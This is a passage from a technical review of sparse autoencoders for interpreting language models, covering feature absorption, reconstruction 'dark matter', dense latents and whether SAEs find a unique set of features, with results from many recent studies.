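"Starts with S" and "short" may not be two separate features in the network. The model might store one vector for each word, with the spelling included, and the S direction might just be what the vectors for S words have in common. Latent 1085 would then describe fairly accurately how the network stores "short". The ablation is some evidence against this, because the later layers used the S component separately from the rest of the vector. But the ablation shows how the network reads the information, which may differ from how it stores it.

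### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) present the best-tested remedy in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. They noticed the problem in a small model trained on children's stories. A 300-latent SAE had a latent that fired on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a 1,000-latent SAE, "Lily" and "Sue" had their own latents, and the general latent no longer fired on them.

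A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian dolls, reconstructs each activation vector several times, using more of its latents each time. The main version for Gemma 2 2B had 65,536 latents and produced one reconstruction from the first 2,048, another from the first 6,144, and so on up to the full set. The loss is the sum of all the reconstruction errors.

In the example with p and c, suppose the first group includes the S latent but not the "short" latent. If the S latent does not fire on "short", the first reconstruction is zero and has a squared error of 2. If it fires at strength 1, the error is 1. Absorption would therefore add 1 to the loss each time "short" occurs, which is far more than it saves in the penalty unless λ is very large.

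With an average of 40 active latents, a Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. It averaged one latent per letter instead of three. However, it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues also found that most designs they compared got worse at several practical tasks as they got larger, while Matryoshka SAEs mostly stayed level or improved.

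Another cost is *feature hedging*, in which a small dictionary merges correlated features because it has no room for each of them. If the S latent had to reconstruct both p and p + c by itself, its best direction would tilt about 13 degrees from p towards "short", given the frequencies above and no sparsity penalty. The first group of a Matryoshka SAE is a small dictionary of this kind, so the design may replace a latent that fails to fire on some inputs where it should with one whose direction is slightly wrong.

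### Penalties on similar latents

In the example, the merged direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the S direction, and c has a similarity of zero. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) therefore penalises each latent for its similarity to its nearest neighbour. To save computation, it compares latents only within random groups of 8,192. On Gemma 2 2B, with 70 active latents, absorption was 65% lower than with BatchTopK. On Llama 3 8B, the rate fell from 0.148 to 0.070. A Matryoshka SAE reached 0.022 on the same model but explained only 72% of the variance, compared with 76% for OrtSAE and 77% for BatchTopK.

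Jin and colleagues change how the penalty adds up activations. For each latent, they square its activations over a batch of inputs, add them up and take the square root. If a batch contains five occurrences of "short" and 20 other S words, the total is √25 + √5 = 7.24 with separate latents and √20 + √10 = 7.63 with absorption, so absorption now gets the larger penalty. They apply this change only to pairs of latents with similar directions, because otherwise it would also merge unrelated features.

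They compared the designs on Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with 65,536 latents, of which 100 were active on average. The output score in the table measures how well the SAE's reconstructions preserve the model's predictions when they replace its activations. A perfect score is 1.

| Design | Absorption rate | Output score | Latents that never fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.9621 | 0.06% |
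| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.9597 | 0.10% |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.9615 | 4.61% |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.9628 | 0.90% |

The absorption rates and output scores are averages over five training runs, and the difference in absorption between C²R and OrtSAE is within the margin of error. The rates also depend heavily on the model. On Qwen3-8B, even BatchTopK had an absorption rate of only 0.007.

Similar latents aren't always a mistake, though a penalty on similarity is based on the assumption that they usually are. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features that occurred together had similar directions when there wasn't room to make them orthogonal. An SAE that forces its latents apart would get such features wrong. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method could suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar.

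### Hierarchies built into the SAE

Muchane and colleagues designed an SAE with a separate top level of latents for general concepts. Part of the loss depends on how well this level does alone. They also push the encoder direction of each top-level latent to be perpendicular to the decoder directions of the others. That wouldn't prevent absorption by itself, because in the example the S encoder p − c is already perpendicular to the merged direction p + c. Any protection probably comes from separating the levels.

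*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) changes the encoder instead. The new encoder picks one latent, subtracts its contribution from the activation vector, and picks the next to explain what remains. A specific latent chosen after a general one therefore only has to account for what the general one left out. The encoder has to repeat this step for every active latent, whereas an ordinary SAE finds them all in one pass.

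Tang and colleagues propose fixing some latents to feature directions, which can help with recovery but requires knowing those directions in advance.

Researchers mostly judge these remedies by the same first-letter test. *Tree SAE* (2026), another hierarchical design, uses it too. Dalili and Mahdavi have extended the test to families of concepts, which is useful because spelling is an unusual property and might not be representative. A low absorption rate also doesn't mean that an SAE has found the network's features. In the tests described earlier, Matryoshka SAEs recovered fewer than a tenth of the 3,200 known features.

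### Using a latent as a detector

Suppose someone finds a latent that fires on harmful requests and uses it as an alarm. Reading the requests that set it off would show whether it gives false alarms, but not which requests it misses. If absorption causes the misses, they will be systematic. For example, the latent could never fire on requests about one poison because that poison has its own latent.

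In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) developed a way to look for misses without labels. They gave a language model 15 texts on which a latent fired and asked it to write ten new ones with the same property. A latent's *sensitivity* is the share of the new texts on which it fires. They tested 2,061 latents from a Gemma Scope SAE that has about a million latents. Most had high sensitivity, but of the 1,347 that were easiest to interpret, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

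The new texts might have been bad imitations, so the researchers asked people to compare them with the originals without knowing which was which. Of the texts that had failed to activate a latent, the raters judged 79% to be indistinguishable from its usual examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew, in all seven designs tested.

The researchers excluded 79% of the latents in SAEs of that size from these figures, because the latents fired too rarely or stopped firing when the text was shortened. Low sensitivity can also have causes other than absorption. And the test could easily miss a case like "short", because the new texts imitate examples on which the latent already fires. A latent that fires on every S word except one could therefore get a perfect score.

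Absorption also makes it harder to edit a model. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter that Gemma gave by switching off the latent for the correct letter and switching on the latent for another. With the best SAEs this worked well on average, but it completely changed the answer for some words and had no effect on others. Absorption would explain at least some of the failures, since switching off latent 6510 doesn't remove the S component that latent 1085 adds.

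Using the latent's decoder direction instead of its activation might get around the gaps. In the example with p and c, the dot product of the activation vector with p is 1 for "short", just as for any other S word. In a real network, that dot product would also include interference from every overlapping feature, and the encoder is supposed to filter out that interference. Anyone with labelled examples can train a linear probe instead, as Smith and colleagues did for harmful intent.

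## Dark matter: what the dictionary leaves unexplained

An absorbed feature is still in the dictionary, although part of it is under the wrong latent. Other parts of an activation vector are missing from the dictionary. Researchers call what is missing *dark matter*, after the unseen matter astronomers infer from its effects, but they use the term for two different things.

In a July 2024 Anthropic update, Olah used "dark matter" to mean features too rare for an SAE to find. Anthropic had trained an SAE that found 13 million features in Claude, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. But Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, so the network may have a hundred times as many features as the SAE had found, or more. He compared dictionary learning to a telescope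 that so far shows only the brightest stars. Features below some frequency may remain impossible to find without much more efficient methods.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses "dark matter" to mean the reconstruction error. This overlaps with the other meaning, features that have no latent, because such a feature adds to the error whenever it occurs. But the error may also contain things other than missing features, and its size is a poor guide to how many features are missing. A feature that occurs once in a billion tokens adds almost nothing to the average error, but a billion such features would average one missing feature per token.

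Either kind of dark matter is an obstacle to the complete list of features that Elhage and colleagues had hoped for. If the latents leave a fifth of the activations unexplained, nobody can conclude from searching the latents that a network has no feature related to deception.

### An error that stops shrinking

The reason to study the error came from OpenAI. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and smaller models, up to 16 million latents. In a simple power law, each doubling of the number of latents would cut the error by the same percentage, and the error would eventually approach zero. The measurements fitted much better with a constant added. For an SAE with n latents, of which k are active at once, the fraction of the variance in GPT-4's activations left unexplained was

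L(n, k) = e^(−0.50) · k^0.26 · n^−(0.017 + 0.042 ln k) + e^(−1.32) · k^−0.085.

With 50 active latents, this formula gives an error of 0.39 for 131,000 latents, 0.33 for a million and 0.27 for 16 million. The last term, which doesn't depend on n, is 0.19, so about 70% of the error at 16 million latents would remain no matter how many more were added. Letting 128 latents be active at once lowers this term only to 0.18.

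The constant is better thought of as a part of the error that shrinks too slowly to notice at the sizes anyone has tried. It can't be permanent, because an SAE with unlimited latents could give every direction its own latent. Gao and colleagues suggest unstructured noise in the activations as one cause. Noise can point in any direction, so extra latents hardly reduce the error it causes.

The model's performance depends partly on what the dictionary leaves unexplained. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstructions from their largest SAE, its loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute.

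This remainder is puzzling under the simplest form of the superposition hypothesis, in which an activation vector is a sum of a few features and nothing else. A dictionary that contained all the features should then leave almost no error. Some error would be expected if a dictionary were just a convenient summary of the vectors, because compression usually loses information. If the error persists as the dictionary grows, either the method is failing to find the features or the activations contain something besides sparse features. Gao and colleagues wrote that it was not clear to them at first why there should be a constant at all.

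### Splitting the error

Engels and colleagues looked for structure in the error by trying to predict it from the activation vector x. For each SAE, they calculated the error e = x − x̂ and fitted a matrix B to make Bx as close as possible to e on average. They call Bx the *linear error* and the rest, e − Bx, the *nonlinear error*.

The two parts of the error should have different causes. Suppose an activation vector is ap + cq, where p and q are perpendicular unit vectors and a and c are the strengths of two features. If the SAE has a latent for p but none for q, the error is cq. Projecting the activation onto q gives exactly this error, so all of it is linear in the activation.

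Now suppose the SAE has both latents, but the one for p fires only when a is above 0.5. The error is then ap when a is below 0.5 and zero otherwise. No matrix can reproduce this dependence on a. If a is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best linear prediction, even with a constant term, explains only a fifth of the variation in the error.

The researchers used 329 SAEs that other groups had trained on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 300 texts of 1,024 tokens through the models and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens unusually well. This left about 247,000 activation vectors, of which they used 150,000 to fit the predictions and the rest to test them.

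They first predicted only the size of the error. A weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector generally explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length, though less in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the token itself or the activation vector's length, did much worse in most layers. Small and large SAEs mostly reconstructed the same tokens badly.

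The error vector itself was harder to predict. The linear part accounted for 15% to 72% of its variance, depending on the SAE. B did more than correct the SAE's tendency to make its reconstructions too short, which was about 10% for the Gemma SAEs. That correction alone would make Bx point in nearly the same direction as x, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.5.

The linear error shrank as the SAEs grew. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant relative to the activations when the number of active latents was held fixed. This was true across a more than tenfold range of SAE sizes, both on average and for individual tokens. In some other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as the SAEs grew. It also fell when more latents were active.

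The nonlinear error therefore seems to make up a large part of the constant in the scaling law, but probably not all of it. Engels and colleagues extrapolated the total error to very large SAEs and found that it levelled off above the nonlinear error, which suggests that some linear error would remain too.

### Do the two parts differ in kind?

Splitting a vector with a regression always produces two parts, so the researchers ran three tests of whether the difference meant anything.

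In one test, Engels and colleagues tried to predict a vector's squared length with a linear function of the vector, which should roughly work if the vector is a sparse sum of features. Suppose each feature i is either off or on at a fixed strength s_i, and the directions y_i are perpendicular. The squared length of the activation vector is then the sum of s_i² over the active features, which equals its dot product with the fixed vector Σ s_i y_i, summed over all features. This remains approximately true if the directions overlap a little. They predicted the squared length of the original activation vectors almost perfectly, but did notably worse with the nonlinear error than with the linear error, so the nonlinear error seems to contain less that resembles a sum of features.

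The linear and nonlinear parts of the error were about the same size for one Gemma 2 9B SAE. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of that error's variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part. A language model's explanations of the new SAEs' latents were about five percentage points more accurate for the linear part.

Finally, they ran the model on the SAE's reconstruction plus one of the two parts of its error. Each part restored the model's performance roughly in proportion to its size. Leaving out the nonlinear part therefore affects later layers and hurts performance.

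Both the linear and the nonlinear error are probably mixtures of missing features and noise, with a larger share of missing features in the linear error. If the linear error were entirely missing features and the nonlinear error entirely noise, the gaps between the new SAEs should have been much larger than five percentage points.

The researchers then tried to reduce the nonlinear error by replacing the SAE's encoder, which has to select its latents in a single step, with gradient pursuit, a slower algorithm that selects them one after another. They kept the learned directions. With the same number of active latents, total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed.

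The other attempt used the fact that the residual stream is a sum of the outputs of earlier parts of the network. SAE reconstructions of those outputs predicted 4% to 14% of the variance in the nonlinear error. That could help people who trace circuits, since they currently have to treat the error as an unexplained input, but most of it remains unexplained.

### What the error might consist of

Engels and colleagues describe the SAE's reconstruction error as the sum of three things: features the SAE has not learned, a dense part of the activations that is not a sparse sum of features, and inaccuracies in how the SAE represents the features it has learned. Features that need more than one direction may also contribute, and these explanations lead to different predictions.

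| Explanation | Kind of error expected | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing features | Mostly linear, if their directions overlap little with others | More latents, or training text in which the features are common |
| Encoder failure | Mostly nonlinear | A better encoder for the same directions |
| Dense features | Linear, if they have dimensions of their own | More active latents, or a part of the SAE with no sparsity limit |
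| Features that are not single directions | Nonlinear, once some latents cover them | More latents, with slow progress, or latents that span several dimensions |

Missing features explain the shrinking linear error well. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) offers further evidence. Its SAEs, trained only on clinical text, left a smaller error than general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, and less of that error was linear. We would expect this if an SAE that doesn't have to cover poetry and computer code can use the latents it saves for rarer medical features.

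Missing features might also cause some of the nonlinear error. In the example with p and q, a matrix could pick out the missing feature because it was perpendicular to the other feature. In superposition there are too many features for that, so a linear readout of a missing feature also picks up interference from the rest. Engels and colleagues had this problem when they tested their method on artificial data. They summed about 100 random directions at a time, chosen from 100,000 in a 4,000-dimensional space, and simulated an SAE by leaving out some of the features. All the error came from missing features, but the unexplained part still rose and fell with the number left out, when it should have stayed constant.

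The method worked much better on more realistic artificial data built from an SAE's own reconstructions. Its estimate of the dense part had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of noise added to those vectors, and its estimate of the SAE's mistakes had a correlation of 0.90 with the amount added to the SAE's output. How far the split can be trusted for a real network therefore depends on how similar the network's features are to the ones an SAE finds. Missing features also may not all stay in the error, since by Dorrell's condition an optimal dictionary has to mix some of them into its latents.

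The failure of gradient pursuit is limited evidence against a poor encoder as the main cause. Gradient pursuit is not guaranteed to find the best combination of latents. It also kept the learned directions, so it could not correct errors caused by slight inaccuracies in them.

### Dense latents

Superposition relies on features being rare, but some information is relevant to nearly every token. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues gave dense features their own dimensions or dropped them. A real network could do the same and superpose its rare features in the remaining dimensions.

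SAEs learn some *dense latents*, which fire on more than a tenth of all tokens and sometimes on nearly half. They are hard to interpret, and some researchers have regarded them as a flaw of training and added penalties to remove them. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether they come from the network instead. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B from the model's activations, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents instead, the new SAE learned dense latents again. Training for longer didn't get rid of the dense latents.

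Dense latents mostly come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. The activation of an ordinary SAE latent can't be negative, so representing a quantity that can be positive or negative takes two latents, one for each sign. Dorrell proved that for data that vary along a single line, the best dictionary uses one latent if the quantity is at its minimum more than half the time, and two opposite latents otherwise. A dense pair is therefore better understood as one feature with positive and negative values.

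Sun and colleagues could explain some of these latents. In early layers, many tracked the token's position in its sentence or paragraph, which is useful at every token, for instance to predict when a sentence will end. In the last layer, about a fifth of the dense latents made tokens starting with a particular letter more or less likely. One of them fired on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affected most started with R. Two other latents in that layer, working as a pair, closely tracked the model's uncertainty about the next token, and removing the pair made the model's predictions more confident.

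The strangest latents were in the middle layers, where their meanings seemed to change from text to text. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers steered the model with such pairs and asked a language model which latent's examples the output resembled. The answer was unclear at most 5% of the time when the examples came from the same text, but between 53% and 80% of the time when they came from other texts. If the meanings do change with the text, these latents work like temporary labels for whatever the text is about, and no fixed description of them would be correct.

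Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are blends of sparse features. Their retraining experiment shows that a particular subspace of the activations is active on most tokens, but not that the latents in it have the right directions. Many dense latents fire together, so other directions in the same subspace could reconstruct that part of the activations equally well.

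The dense latents also capture only as much dense structure as an SAE has room for. A dense part with 500 independent dimensions would need about 500 latents active on a typical token, so an SAE limited to 50 active latents would have to leave most of it in the error. Increasing the total number of latents would hardly help. This fits the constant in the scaling law and would explain why some linear error seems to remain in very large SAEs. Engels and colleagues suggest giving SAEs an extra component for dense information, with no sparsity limit but only a few dimensions.

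### Curved sets of activations

If a feature needs several dimensions, as the circles for weekdays do, an SAE may need many latents to cover it, and if it has too few, an error remains. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, which cover every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they measured how quickly the error fell as the SAEs grew. They compared this rate with the shape of the set of activation vectors, in particular its *intrinsic dimension* (the number of independent ways in which a vector can change locally) and its curvature.

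A few latents can cover only a flat piece of space, and a curved surface bends away from any flat piece that touches it. The gap grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance from the point of contact. Larger SAEs should therefore help less in layers where the activations are more curved. In Gemma 2 9B, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation between layers in how fast the error fell. It also predicted results for held-out layers better than depth did.

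Curvature and intrinsic dimension rise and fall together in real models, so Zaher and colleagues also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces for which they could set the two separately. For surfaces with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension mostly determined how fast the reconstruction error fell as the SAEs grew, while curvature better predicted how much error remained at the largest SAE size. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

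These results make curvature a plausible source of at least part of the constant. The direct evidence from real models is more limited, because only six layers had SAEs of enough different sizes to estimate a constant. In each model, the layers with more curved activations had larger constants. Zaher and colleagues don't claim that the remaining error would persist in an infinitely large SAE. Their measurements also describe a layer's activations as a whole, not individual features. Many straight features switching on and off could produce a jagged set of vectors that such measurements might register as curved.

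### When a few tokens dominate the measurement

The size of the error that all these explanations concern is hard to measure. In many language models, a few tokens have *massive activations*, vectors ten to a hundred times longer than those of any other token, which can dominate any average of squared errors.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that massive activations can put up to 99.9% of a layer's variance along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets an excellent score almost regardless of how well it reconstructs the rest. If the direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it nearly perfectly, the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance is 1/(1 − w) times the reported unexplained fraction. Their SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33%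 of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, about 890 times the reported fraction.

The distortion can go the other way if an SAE reconstructs the massive activations badly. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports that in layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the error. The earlier studies were less exposed to this problem because Gao and colleagues rescaled every vector to the same length, and Engels and colleagues left out the start of each text, where massive activations are common.

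Delisle and Tan also tried removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards. This reduced the error in the other directions by a third for Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% for the other models they tested. Their ordinary SAEs had left between 12% and 33% of the variance in those directions unexplained, so most of the dark matter remained.

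## Canonical features: whether there is one correct list

An SAE might not find the network's features even if it reconstructs every activation vector perfectly. A second SAE could reconstruct the same vectors equally well with a different list of latents, leaving open which list is right. A safety claim based on searching one list is worth much less if it fails for the other.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique (there are no equally good variants), complete (it includes every necessary feature) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Researchers first hoped that neurons would be canonical units, and later that the latents of a large enough sparse autoencoder (SAE) would be.

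Completeness, atomicity and uniqueness have separate tests, and an SAE can pass one and fail another. To test completeness, one can add latents to the SAE and see whether it improves. To test atomicity, one can try to break its latents down, and to test uniqueness, one can retrain it from a different random start.

### Completeness: moving latents between SAEs

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, with sizes doubling from 768 latents to 98,304. From the smallest SAE to the largest, the average squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while the number of latents active at once rose only from 35 to 44.

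To find out what the larger SAEs had learned, the researchers added latents from them to smaller SAEs, a method they call *stitching*. This is possible because an SAE's output is a sum of its latents' contributions. If the smaller SAE has nothing like the new latent, its reconstructions should improve. If it already has an equivalent, both latents add the same thing and the reconstruction overshoots.

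Testing every combination would take far too long, so the researchers used decoder directions as a shortcut. For each latent in the larger SAE, they found the latent in the smaller SAE with the most similar decoder direction. If the cosine similarity was below 0.7, they called the larger SAE's latent *novel*, and otherwise a *reconstruction latent*. Adding a novel latent usually lowered the error and adding a reconstruction latent usually raised it, so the shortcut works reasonably well.

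They then turned each SAE into the next larger one in two stages. First, they added the novel latents one at a time. Second, they linked any two of the remaining latents, one from each SAE, that had a similarity of at least 0.7. They swapped each connected group as a unit, replacing the small SAE's latents with the large SAE's. These swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second SAE, 657 were novel, and adding them to the smallest SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure". No latent in the smallest SAE had a similarity to it much above 0.3. On text where this latent fired, the smallest SAE's error was 22% higher than on other text, while the error of the SAE that had the latent was 13% higher.

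The smaller SAEs therefore miss some features altogether, which is a stronger kind of incompleteness than having coarse latents. The measured number of missing features depends on the similarity threshold, which the researchers chose by inspection. They used 0.4 instead of 0.7 for two Gemma Scope SAEs. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.69 are only 46 degrees apart, so some "novel" latents may be narrower versions of old ones. The test also can't show that any SAE is complete, because a larger one could always contain something new.

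### Atomicity: blue squares and Einstein

Some reconstruction latents in the larger SAE resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once, which ordinary feature splitting doesn't explain. They looked like combinations of the smaller SAE's latents, so a larger dictionary may not be a simple remedy if small ones are incomplete.

Leask and colleagues illustrate this with an example they credit to Lewis Smith's forum post *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction. An SAE with six latents can describe any coloured shape by using two of them, such as "blue" and "square". An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination and use only one at a time. As with "short", using one merged latent instead of two separate ones reduces the L1 penalty or, in a TopK SAE, takes up fewer of the allowed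 active latents.

The SAE now has nine latents instead of six and a lower loss, but it no longer has a latent for "blue". This happens without any hierarchy, since colour and shape are independent. Representing combinations takes many latents (100 instead of 20 for ten colours and ten shapes), so this should happen mostly in large SAEs. The main argument against canonical units is that small SAEs omit features and large ones combine them, so there may be no size at which an SAE is both complete and atomic.

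One can look for fused latents by training a second SAE, called a *meta-SAE*, on the decoder directions of the first. It rewrites each direction as a sum of a few *meta-latents*. It should find the six basic directions when given the nine combined ones. Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents on their SAE with 49,152 latents, and it used an average of four meta-latents per direction.

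A latent for Albert Einstein was decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To check such decompositions, the researchers gave a language model the explanations of a latent's meta-latents and asked it which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

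This is good evidence that the latents have internal structure, but weaker evidence that the network builds "Einstein" from these parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. It also decomposed a latent for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities, the last of which seems to reflect where such companies are based. A network short of space could place an indivisible "Einstein" feature near the directions for science and Germany, as the toy models did with features that occurred together, and a meta-SAE would still find those parts.

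In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) wrote the directions of an SAE with 4,096 latents as sums of directions from one with 131,072. A latent that responded to "transform" split into latents for the word itself, the Transformers films, electrical transformers and geometric transformations. Leask and colleagues had done the reverse, describing the latents of a large SAE as compounds of a small one's. Both sets of parts make sense to a reader, so a sensible decomposition can't establish by itself which latents are basic.

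*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) uses the idea as a training method. It trains a small meta-SAE alongside the main SAE and penalizes the main SAE for directions that the meta-SAE can easily reconstruct. On GPT-2 large, this lowered a measure of how much latents fire together by 7.5% and raised the scores of their explanations by 7.6%. Inserting the main SAE's reconstructions into the model raised the model's loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary SAE. These changes are modest, perhaps because the penalty is weak or because most latents had little to separate.

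### Uniqueness: the same data from different random starts

An SAE's weights start as random numbers determined by a *seed*. If SAEs discover a fixed list of features, changing the seed shouldn't much change which features they find.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with pairs of SAEs that saw the same data in the same order. Latents have no natural order, so the researchers paired them across the two SAEs using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average similarity. They matched encoder directions and decoder directions separately, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

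By this measure, two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words.

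Leask and colleagues had found that 94% of latents had a close match in another SAE of the same size. Their criterion was looser than Paulo and Belrose's, because it ignored the encoder and let several latents share a match, but the SAE design probably matters more. Leask and colleagues used an L1 penalty, while Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK and found more agreement when they tried an L1 penalty. Agreement fell as SAEs got larger or had more active latents, and rose with longer training.

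In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often each latent recurs across SAEs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. They call a latent *stable* if at least 95% of the other SAEs have a direction whose similarity to it is at least 0.7, and *unstable* if at most 5% do. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable. The table compares designs for the same layer and number of latents.

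| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62% | 3% |

The L1 design has the most agreement but also the worst reconstructions. Some of the disagreement in the other designs may therefore concern a part of the activations that the L1 design fails to reconstruct.

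Removing some of the stable latents worsened the reconstructions and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers chose that ratio because unstable latents fire less often. The unstable latents mostly responded to punctuation, capital letters and pieces of words. Longer training made more latents stable, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

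In a GPT-2 with random weights, hardly any latents were stable across seeds, and this held over a wide range of similarity thresholds. Many latents still had automatic explanations with high scores. So the agreement between seeds depends on something the network has learned, which makes it better evidence than a high-scoring automatic explanation.

### Attempts to make SAEs agree

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that agreement between runs should be a standard test of an SAE, partly because nobody can reuse an interpretation of a latent that disappears in the next run. They find the best one-to-one matching between the latents of different runs and average the similarity of the matched pairs. TopK SAEs trained on a language model reached 0.80, which isn't comparable to the 42% figure because an average also counts near misses. In an artificial test with 16 features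 in 8 dimensions, TopK SAEs with the right k and number of latents reached about 0.97. The average similarity between runs also tracked how well the SAEs had recovered the true features.

Several groups have since tried to make separately trained SAEs agree more. *Aligned Training* (2026) forces the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions to be 1. In ordinary SAEs, many latents have a dot product near zero, and the researchers regard these as artifacts. With the constraint, SAEs trained from different seeds agreed more and had almost no dead latents. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with those that recurred most. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) works out conditions under which two trained SAEs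 must agree.

Agreement between seeds is evidence that there is one correct list, but not proof, because every seed could learn the same nine coloured shapes. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) may have found a case of this in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They compared three seeds on Pythia-70m and found that 64% of latents were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128 and only 3% with 256. When they tried to predict from a single SAE which latents would be stable, the best single predictor was how similar a latent's direction was to those of its ten nearest neighbours.

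Latents in crowded regions recurred across seeds more often than isolated ones. The isolated directions had been expected to be more stable, because every seed should be forced to find them. A crowded latent could in theory count as recurring by matching a different latent nearby, but that doesn't seem to have happened, because the matched latents fired on the same tokens (the median correlation was 0.90).

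Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts that every run has to represent. Peng and colleagues, who address crowding in general, propose instead that directions cluster when they share an ingredient, as "blue square" and "blue circle" share "blue". If they are right, some of the most reproducible latents may be among the least atomic.

### Units for explanation

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, October 2026) starts from the purpose of the latents, which is to explain a model's behaviour to people. It defines an *atomic interpretable unit* as one to which an explanation assigns credit without breaking it down further. Ideally, units and concepts match one to one, which gives four criteria: no two units represent the same concept, every concept has a unit, no unit represents several concepts, and every unit is used. The paper adds a fifth criterion,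 that only a few units are active at once, because people can't follow an explanation with a thousand terms.

"Atomic" here is relative to a set of concepts at a chosen level of detail. If an SAE has fewer latents than there are concepts, some latents must cover several concepts or some concepts must have no latent. If it has more, some latents must be duplicates or unused. The framework doesn't specify how many concepts there are, and Zhang and Wang acknowledge that nobody has the full set for a real language model. The framework can therefore be used to rank SAEs for a given purpose, but not to determine whether the network has units of its own.

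Its main new measurement concerns what Zhang and Wang call *dominant* latents, those that account for a large share of the total activation. The ten most frequently active latents typically supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input, even in SAEs with many thousands of latents. An average over all latents hides how good these few are, so the test samples latents at every level of dominance. A language model is given an explanation of a latent and three texts, on which the latent's activation was low, medium and high. It must rank the texts by activation, which random guessing would get right one time in six.

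Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8% and the rest scored 64.1%. Most people would have hoped the dominant latents would score higher, though the difference is small and two of the seven designs didn't show it. In the typical SAE, a latent in the top quarter also had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates (latents with a closely matching decoder direction) as the average active latent.

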